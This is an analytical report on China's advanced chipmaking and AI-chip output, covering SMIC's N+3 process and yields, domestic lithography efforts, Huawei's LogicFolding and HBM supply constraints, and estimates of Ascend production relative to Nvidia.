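Self-aligned double patterning gets the same result from one exposure. The factory prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a thin film over them, etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' side walls, and then removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, doubling the number of lines the scanner printed. The width of these lines depends on the thickness of the film, which the factory can control very precisely. Repeating the process on these walls doubles the number of lines again. This method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap.

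Double patterning alone would not get SMIC to N+3. Immersion lithography has a half-pitch limit of 35.7 nm, so a single exposure can print lines no closer than 71.5 nm apart. Doubling reduces that spacing to 35.7 nm, but N+3 needs 32.5 nm. At least the tightest layers must therefore need more than two rounds of patterning.

A layer that needs four exposures occupies a scanner for about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. Each extra round also needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Alignment errors matter more as well. If lines and gaps are both 16 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, one gap shrinks to 12 nm and its neighbour grows to 20 nm, and the narrow gap may cause a short circuit. Each step can also ruin some dies. If 40 additional steps each spoil half a percent of them, the factory loses about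 18 percent of its dies.

### From the 2023 phone chip to N+3

Huawei was once among TSMC's largest customers. According to SemiAnalysis, it was the only buyer of TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020, it had to use Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, and US controls limited it to versions without 5G. In late 2023 it returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on a 7 nm-class process called N+2. This process was less advanced than the 5 nm one TSMC had used for Huawei's Kirin three years earlier, but a Chinese factory could now make the processor for a flagship phone. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process, and it was unclear at the time how much further SMIC could go without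 newer lithography machines.

SMIC has advanced at least one step further, to a process called N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified in a later phone chip, the Kirin 9030. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors, fits about 224 million. Finished chips usually fall short of such ratings because they contain much besides tightly packed logic; the H100, for example, averages about 98 million. The ratio is still a fair guide, and it means that SMIC needs about twice as much silicon as TSMC for the same number of transistors.

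Epoch AI expects that ratio to last. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20 percent, to 137 million. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one for 2029. SMIC could go further with DUV only by using even more exposures per layer, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to get past the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

Sources call SMIC's N+3 process either 7 nm or 5 nm-class, and some articles use both terms. SMIC has not published a roadmap that would settle the matter, and a node name is only a label, so the classification depends on whether analysts consider the process's lineage or its transistor density. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a scaled-down development of SMIC's earlier 7 nm-class process. SemiAnalysis assesses its density as close to that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TechInsights found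 it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The main evidence for calling N+3 a "5 nm" process is the 32.5 nm spacing of its fine metal lines. That is tighter than the roughly 36 nm Intel uses in many high-performance parts of its Panther Lake processor, which is made on the much newer 18A process. But density also depends on the spacing of the transistors' gates and the height of the standard circuit blocks, and a few very tight layers don't make up for looser ones. SemiAnalysis also judged N+3 less mature and more expensive than its Western equivalents because it relies heavily on multiple patterning. Epoch AI's "5–7 nm-class" is probably the fairest label.

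### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Five months later, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month. China reportedly aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

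Tom's Hardware treats Nikkei's numbers as monthly and adds an estimate from the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese production at 22/28 nm and below. That would leave considerably less than 45,000 for 7 nm. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing capacity with output, since a new production line takes a long time to reach full speed, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

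SMIC's advanced production is hard to estimate from its accounts, because they combine old and new processes. In the third quarter of 2026 the company used 97.3 percent of its capacity, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Its total monthly capacity was equivalent to 1.117 million 200 mm wafers, or about half a million of the 300 mm wafers that advanced factories use. Based on the estimates above, advanced production would be between 4 and 12 percent of that total.

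*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that in late November an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank estimated that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity, and said that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Memory shortages also delay AI chips, so the wait isn't due to SMIC's limits alone.

Other Chinese companies are also working on advanced chips. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's network of factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026, but the Nikkei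 figure makes that look unlikely for advanced chips.

New manufacturing capacity also takes months to produce finished processors. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend processor. Logic wafers also take months to make, and multiple patterning adds to that time. A production line that opens in the autumn will therefore add few AI chips before the following spring.

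### Why large dies fail more often

A single speck of dust or badly printed line can ruin a die. If such defects land at random, the share of dies that escape them all is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Every additional square millimetre reduces the yield by the same proportion, so the losses compound.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip, assuming that 70 percent of the dies work. That fixes the defect density:

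D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 = 0.0026 per mm²,

or about one fatal defect in every 384 mm². For an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a scanner can print at once, the same density gives

e^(−0.0026 × 800) = 0.12.

A factory that makes phone chips quite successfully would throw away seven out of eight dies of that size.

The table applies this defect density to the dies in Huawei's two recent AI chips. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation for a 300 mm wafer.

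| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The Ascend 910C and 950 each combine two dies in one package. On these assumptions, a wafer provides enough working dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 of the newer 950s. Each 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than a 910C, but the wafer still yields about twice as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the dies smaller. Huawei could use large dies in the 910C while many of them came from TSMC, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes small dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

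The 950's smaller dies greatly reduce the manufacturing capacity needed. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026. To keep up that pace with 910Cs alone, SMIC would have to process about 13,000 wafers a month at these yields, which is most of China's advanced output by the lowest estimate. With 950s alone, it would need about 4,000. Smaller dies have drawbacks, since data has to pass between them and the packaging step can fail, but the saving in wafers is large enough to offset much of this.

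SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the 70 percent is only Epoch AI's assumption, so the real yields may be quite different. Designers can also make some flawed dies usable by building in spare processing cores and switching off the faulty ones, which raises the usable yield of large AI chips above what the formula suggests. A 2025 Korean press report, reposted on SemiWiki as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, predicted a yield of around 30 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process and prices about 50 percent above TSMC's. That yield is hard to interpret without a die size, because 30 percent would be respectable for a 910C die but very poor for a phone chip. Patel and colleagues reported that only a small part of SMIC's capacity was going to Ascend dies in 2025 because phone processors made better business sense, which is a more indirect sign of the yield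 problem.

### Chinese immersion scanners

SMIC makes these processors with machines from ASML. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion scanner that Chinese companies can still buy, can make 7 nm-class chips and probably finer ones if someone subsidises the slow output and low yields. China provided about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

In late July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027. A day later, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has since absorbed teams from the lithography firm SMEE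 and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and that testing in chip factories was beginning.

ASML's shares fell by about 8 percent in a day on the news. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, contrasts the news with a forecast made a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The group had expected China to build immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still turn out right, because five machines being tested are not commercial scale.

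Potkin's source said the machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that mass production depends on yield, throughput, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers, and a handful of new scanners can't yet demonstrate any of those. The machines can print 28 nm-class chips, whose lines are wider than 28 nm, with one exposure per layer. Making 7 nm chips would take multiple patterning, where small alignment errors do far more harm, so a scanner that passes its 28 nm tests could still be useless for making Ascend AI chips.

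Even with a perfect domestic scanner, Chinese chipmakers would need foreign chemicals. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese companies dominate that market. Photoresist expires within months, so it is much harder to stockpile than machines.

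These objections are mostly about competing with ASML, but the Chinese machines could matter well before they can do that. Although a slow, unreliable scanner is a poor purchase while ASML is still selling, it would be very valuable to SMIC as a fallback under an embargo. For now, Aishengna's machines would most likely help by handling some of the less demanding layers, leaving SMIC's best ASML scanners for the tightest ones.

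### The EUV prototype

Potkin's December 2025 investigation reported that a team including former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen and finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

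Recruits worked under false names to keep the project secret, and signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Potkin's sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The team also salvaged parts from old ASML machines and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype therefore does not meet the strict test of self-sufficiency, though the project aims to meet it eventually.

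The Chinese EUV prototype's greatest weakness is its optics. The German company Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, each of which takes months to make, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Imperfect mirrors blur the image and waste light that the machine needs.

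ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019, which suggests a long wait for China. China should be faster, since it knows that the design works and can study finished machines. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen prototype was already complete. His remark may still hold for a machine that can make chips in a factory, but the timing is a reason to distrust confident outside estimates.

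In the most recent public news, from October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed one component of an EUV machine, a light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese parts. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The sources in ASML's production machines deliver 250 watts or more. Because a dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, a 15-watt machine would process wafers at most about 6 percent as fast, even with mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

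Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts in South Korea doubt China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China announces EUV progress partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He said China had announced a 193 nm scanner some years ago, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects need results to show their funders. Both explanations fit a company that shows off a light source at a press event, but they fit the Shenzhen prototype less well because the government had gone to great lengths to hide it.

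The official 2028 target and the Korean experts' estimate of a decade also refer to different achievements. A prototype that prints a few working chips in 2030 would still have to become a product that runs continuously, and SMIC would then have to develop a manufacturing process around it. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to lift SMIC's limits until after 2030, which seems reasonable even if the insiders are right about the prototype.

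### LogicFolding

Huawei is also trying to fit more transistors into a chip without printing smaller ones. Its technique, LogicFolding, divides a circuit between two stacked layers of silicon. Signals that used to run several millimetres across a die can instead travel a short vertical distance to the other layer. Shorter paths let the chip run faster or use less power. They also reduce the need for buffers, small circuits that refresh signals along long wires but take up space.

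Splitting a fast logic circuit across two layers requires an enormous number of connections between them. Manufacturers usually join stacked memory dies with tiny beads of solder, but these are too large and too far apart for this purpose. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. The factory polishes both surfaces extremely flat, with the pads set into an insulating layer, and presses them together so that the insulation sticks. Heat then makes the copper expand until facing pads fuse. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, but flash runs cool and tolerates defects, which makes it much easier to stack than logic.

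Huawei's first folded processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026 in a folding phone. In October it appeared in the Mate 90 Pro Max, the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models, while the other two got unfolded Kirins (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Limiting the chip to the top model may mean that it is still costly or hard to make in quantity, though phone companies often save their best processor for their top model.

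Huawei says the new chip raises its flagship phone's performance by 42 percent, according to Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*. Huawei has also reported 54 percent higher transistor density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher top clock speed, according to Epoch AI. Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one, and on that basis density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre. Huawei must count differently from Epoch AI, which puts N+3 at 113 million. If the layers are the same size, they average 119 million per square millimetre each, compared with 155 million for the flat chip. Folding the chip into two layers saves space inside the phone but uses more silicon for each transistor, and SMIC has to produce that silicon.

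A teardown by the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan helps explain the lower average. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the upper die, which does most of the computing, appears to come from SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one from the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections bring power and signals up from below, and the space around them takes about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic Huawei has stacked, because the lower die holds mostly cache and input/output circuits. The chip is an early, partial version of LogicFolding on either account, but Bùi's is more favourable. Bùi reports that each major block spans both dies and that, in the main processor core, the cache sits directly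 beneath the circuits that use it.

Stacking is much harder for large AI chips. A phone processor gives off perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend gives off hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape past the upper one. Larger dies also warp more and are harder to align and supply with power. Yield is a problem again because both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect density in the table, 49 percent of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 12 percent of stacks made from 400 mm² dies and less than 2 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. The factory can avoid much of this compounding by testing dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would still lose two good dies each time a bond failed.

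On the roadmap Epoch AI sets out, the first folded Ascend is the 990, in 2030. Until then, Huawei plans to improve the process on three more generations of phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions and give its manufacturing partners plenty of practice. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power, cost more and have lower yields than a flat chip made on a real 1.4 nm process. Nvidia's Feynman processors, due in 2028, will reportedly also stack dies, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, so Nvidia would have both the extra layer and smaller transistors two years before the first folded Ascend.

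LogicFolding suits Huawei partly because China can still buy much of the equipment. Export controls don't cover most wafer bonders and alignment machines, whose leading makers include the Dutch company Besi and Austria's EV Group. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Chinese alternatives are beginning to appear, including a hybrid bonder that the toolmaker Naura introduced in March 2026. For now, though, Huawei's workaround for extreme ultraviolet lithography depends largely on European equipment that the allies have chosen not to restrict. They do restrict some of the equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections, which Huawei will need more of if it tries to stack three or more layers.

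## Memory supply and how much computing power China produces

In 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. At the yields Epoch AI assumes, the logic dies for 1.5 million Ascend processors would take about 9,000 wafers a month, around half the lowest estimate of China's advanced wafer output. Patel and colleagues forecast this memory bottleneck in 2025. They also noted that Chinese officials had asked Washington in trade talks for looser controls on HBM, but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

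### Why AI chips need stacked memory

A language model generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. A chip that holds 100 gigabytes (GB) of weights and reads 4 terabytes (TB) per second needs 25 milliseconds to read them all, so it can produce at most 40 tokens a second for one user. At 1.6 TB per second, the limit drops to 16. Operators serve many users together so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every user. But the chip must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, so memory speed still limits how many users it can serve.

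Engineers call this stage decode. It follows prefill, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. Prefill involves many calculations for every byte the chip reads, so it depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. Training also involves a lot of arithmetic, but it needs plenty of fast memory to hold intermediate results.

HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection to the logic die. The memory stack and the logic die share an interposer, a slab of silicon with room for thousands of tiny parallel wires, while ordinary memory sits some distance away on the circuit board. To build a stack, the manufacturer etches vertical holes through memory dies, fills them with copper to carry data through the stack, thins the dies to tens of micrometres, and solders eight or more of them on top of one another. Successive generations (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4) have become faster,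 with taller stacks.

Thin dies crack and warp, heat builds up between them, and a single bad joint can ruin the whole stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate the losses at CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. In their model, 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies pass testing and 70 percent survive stacking and packaging, which gives

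0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245,

or about a quarter of what the wafers could have provided. These figures are for stacks of eight. If all the packaging losses came from bonding, 70 percent over eight layers would mean that about 96 percent of bonds succeed, and at that rate only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

### The stockpile of Korean memory

BIS announced controls on HBM at the start of December 2024 but gave suppliers until 31 December to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the meantime. Samsung had struggled to sell HBM to the makers of American AI chips, and both Samsung and its Chinese buyers had time to prepare because the press had been predicting the rule for months. Samsung's direct sales to China came to 11.4 million stacks overall, and other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. That was enough for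 about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight 16 GB stacks each.

Epoch AI works out how much of this was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and lost a fifth of its memory in packaging. Huawei's share was then

13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB.

From late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. With packaging losses, these used

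(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB.

The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory instead of memory from the stockpile. It estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in the smuggling, treating all revenue above their normal sales as HBM sold at $15 per GB. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. In its model, Huawei uses up the stockpile in 2026.

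Some foreign memory will probably keep reaching China. Industry sources told Wang and colleagues that Chinese companies buy HBM through foreign offices or partner companies, which send it on to China. Chinese companies also import partly assembled modules, which exporters can still ship legally because they don't count as finished processors. The companies then remove the HBM and package it with their own chips.

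### CXMT's choice between HBM and ordinary memory

CXMT began in 2016 in the city of Hefei, whose government put up most of the early money and accepted losses for nearly a decade. The company licensed patents that came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda and the large foreign manufacturers. By most measures it is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it has used very little of its capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that to change:

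| End of year | Total wafers per month | Wafers per month for HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

CXMT has little commercial reason to do this. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM so profitable that CXMT's operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. That seems likely, given how much Beijing wants domestic AI chips, but forecasts of Huawei's output then depend partly on a political decision that would reduce CXMT's profits.

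Equipment is a smaller obstacle for now. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of machines because it expected to be put on the Entity List, though it was not listed at the time. CXMT could also still buy advanced tools from Japanese suppliers for making the vertical connections.

### A processor that avoids the shortage

Huawei responded to the shortage by splitting its 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for prefill and went into mass production in the first quarter. Its 128 GB of memory runs at 1.6 TB per second, half the speed of the memory in the 910C. The 950DT, for decode and training, has up to 144 GB running at 4 TB per second. The split lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for work that needs it.

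Converge Digest says both versions use HBM, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM and thinks it is something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities. The low speed fits this view. So does a picture said to show the 950PR, where the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The available evidence favours Epoch AI's view, though a teardown could settle the question.

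### Rebuilding the 2026 estimate

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support. It counts a 950 as 0.51 of an H100, because the 950 is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The 910C has no native support for that 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. The table's figure of 0.79 for the 910C is worked out from Epoch AI's total.

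| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Korean stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

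Foreign memory accounts for about 43 percent of this computing power and Chinese HBM for only 14 percent. Most of the foreign memory comes from the stockpile, so Huawei will have to replace more than a third of its 2026 output in 2027 before its output can grow.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of that is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8 percent.

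Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total computing power is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. Broadcom, another American company, supplies Google's TPU chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

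The estimate for Chinese HBM is sensitive to timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and allows for the five months that production takes. Together, these choices reduce the estimated output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and that the 950DTs have 96 GB of memory instead of the full 144 GB.

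Two outside figures are consistent with the total, but neither is a fully independent check. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR and a Wall Street Journal figure of 1.5 million Ascends for the year both come from reporting on Huawei's plans. Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in China in the first half, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. Its $12 billion revenue forecast implies slightly fewer, about 1.3 million cards at its 2025 average revenue per card. A total somewhat below 1.5 million seems quite possible.

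Huawei's customers are already competing for the 950DT. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60 percent, telling customers that components were in short supply.

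### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts made in 2025 disagreed widely about Huawei's production.

| Forecast | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | none given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
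| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |
| IDC's count of shipments in China | 812,000 | 572,000 (first half) |

Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2025 was very close, though they published it when most of the year had passed. McGuire considered 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, but it turned out to be about right. The Commerce Department's figure looks far too low compared with IDC's count of 1.65 million Chinese-branded cards. The department's figure would look less wrong if it covered only chips fabricated in China, since TSMC had made many of Huawei's dies.

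Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was much too low. They assumed that the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025 and that no more would come in, but Huawei still had some of the stockpile and smuggling continued. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale, but the 950PR made it useful by doing only part of the work. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was more accurate. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 240,000, although these have less memory each.

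McGuire's median case for 2026 will probably be too low and the high case too high, since Huawei's pace in the first half was equivalent to 1.14 million chips a year. Even the high case gave Huawei only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate with half a million fewer chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, while Epoch AI assumes 5.9 million. McGuire's 2 million Ascends would have 5.6 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's total for Nvidia. Forecasts of Huawei's production were often off by a factor of two or more, but Nvidia's lead is so large that these errors hardly affect the comparison.

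### Huawei's roadmap and the changes of September 2026

In September 2025 Huawei announced a plan to release one new generation of Ascend chips each year, and Fortune reported the planned dates. A year later Huawei brought some of those dates forward. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives the new dates and specifications. The table shows speeds in PFLOPS, or thousand trillion operations per second.

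| Chip | 2025 plan | Current plan | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | in production | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | up to 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | not given | 8 | not given | not given |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | not given | 14.4 TB/s |
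| 980 | none | 2029 | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The 960DT would be the first Ascend to match the H100's 8-bit speed, more than four years after Nvidia released that chip. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, points out that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect. SMIC's process hardly changes between the 950 and the 960, so Epoch AI expects most of the improvement to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make manufacturing harder.

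On paper, the new schedule considerably reduces Nvidia's lead in 2027. Epoch AI's figures, which predate the announcement, show the gap in 4-bit speed growing from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, when Nvidia would have the 35-PFLOPS Rubin and Huawei the 2-PFLOPS 950. Rubin would be just under 9 times as fast as a 960DT and about 4.4 times as fast as a 960PR. However, Huawei said only that the 960DT would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter, and customers might not receive large numbers of them for many months.

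The earlier 960DT would do much less for Huawei's total output as long as HBM is the limit. A 960DT with 288 GB has twice the computing power of a full 950DT but uses twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM yields the same total computing power with either chip. Compared with the 96 GB version of the 950DT, a 960DT with 288 GB would provide a third less computing power from the same amount of memory. Huawei can avoid this by selling 960DTs with less memory. The 960PR could raise total output more if, like the 950PR, it doesn't need HBM, but Huawei has not announced the 960PR's memory.

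### Why performance per chip becomes the limit by 2028

Epoch AI also asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. The answer for 2026 is about 121,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia. Epoch AI divides that gap into how much more working HBM Nvidia has and how much more arithmetic Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte of it:

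2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding from almost nothing and should waste less of what it makes. Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic grows as it moves to its Rubin Ultra chip, which Epoch AI expects to reach 38 PFLOPS with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's main chip in 2028 would be the 960, still made on SMIC's 5–7 nm-class process. By then, extra HBM would help Huawei less because each gigabyte would support much less arithmetic than in Nvidia's chips. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be just under 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

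How far the limit shifts depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, which isn't finished. Nvidia first planned about 1 TB, but because of the memory shortage it is considering as little as 192 GB. With the full terabyte, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte in 2028 would be about 3 times instead of 9, and memory would remain Huawei's larger problem. Huawei could also copy Nvidia by putting less memory beside each unit of arithmetic. It would then need more logic dies from SMIC, and wafers could become the limit again.

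Smuggling memory would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

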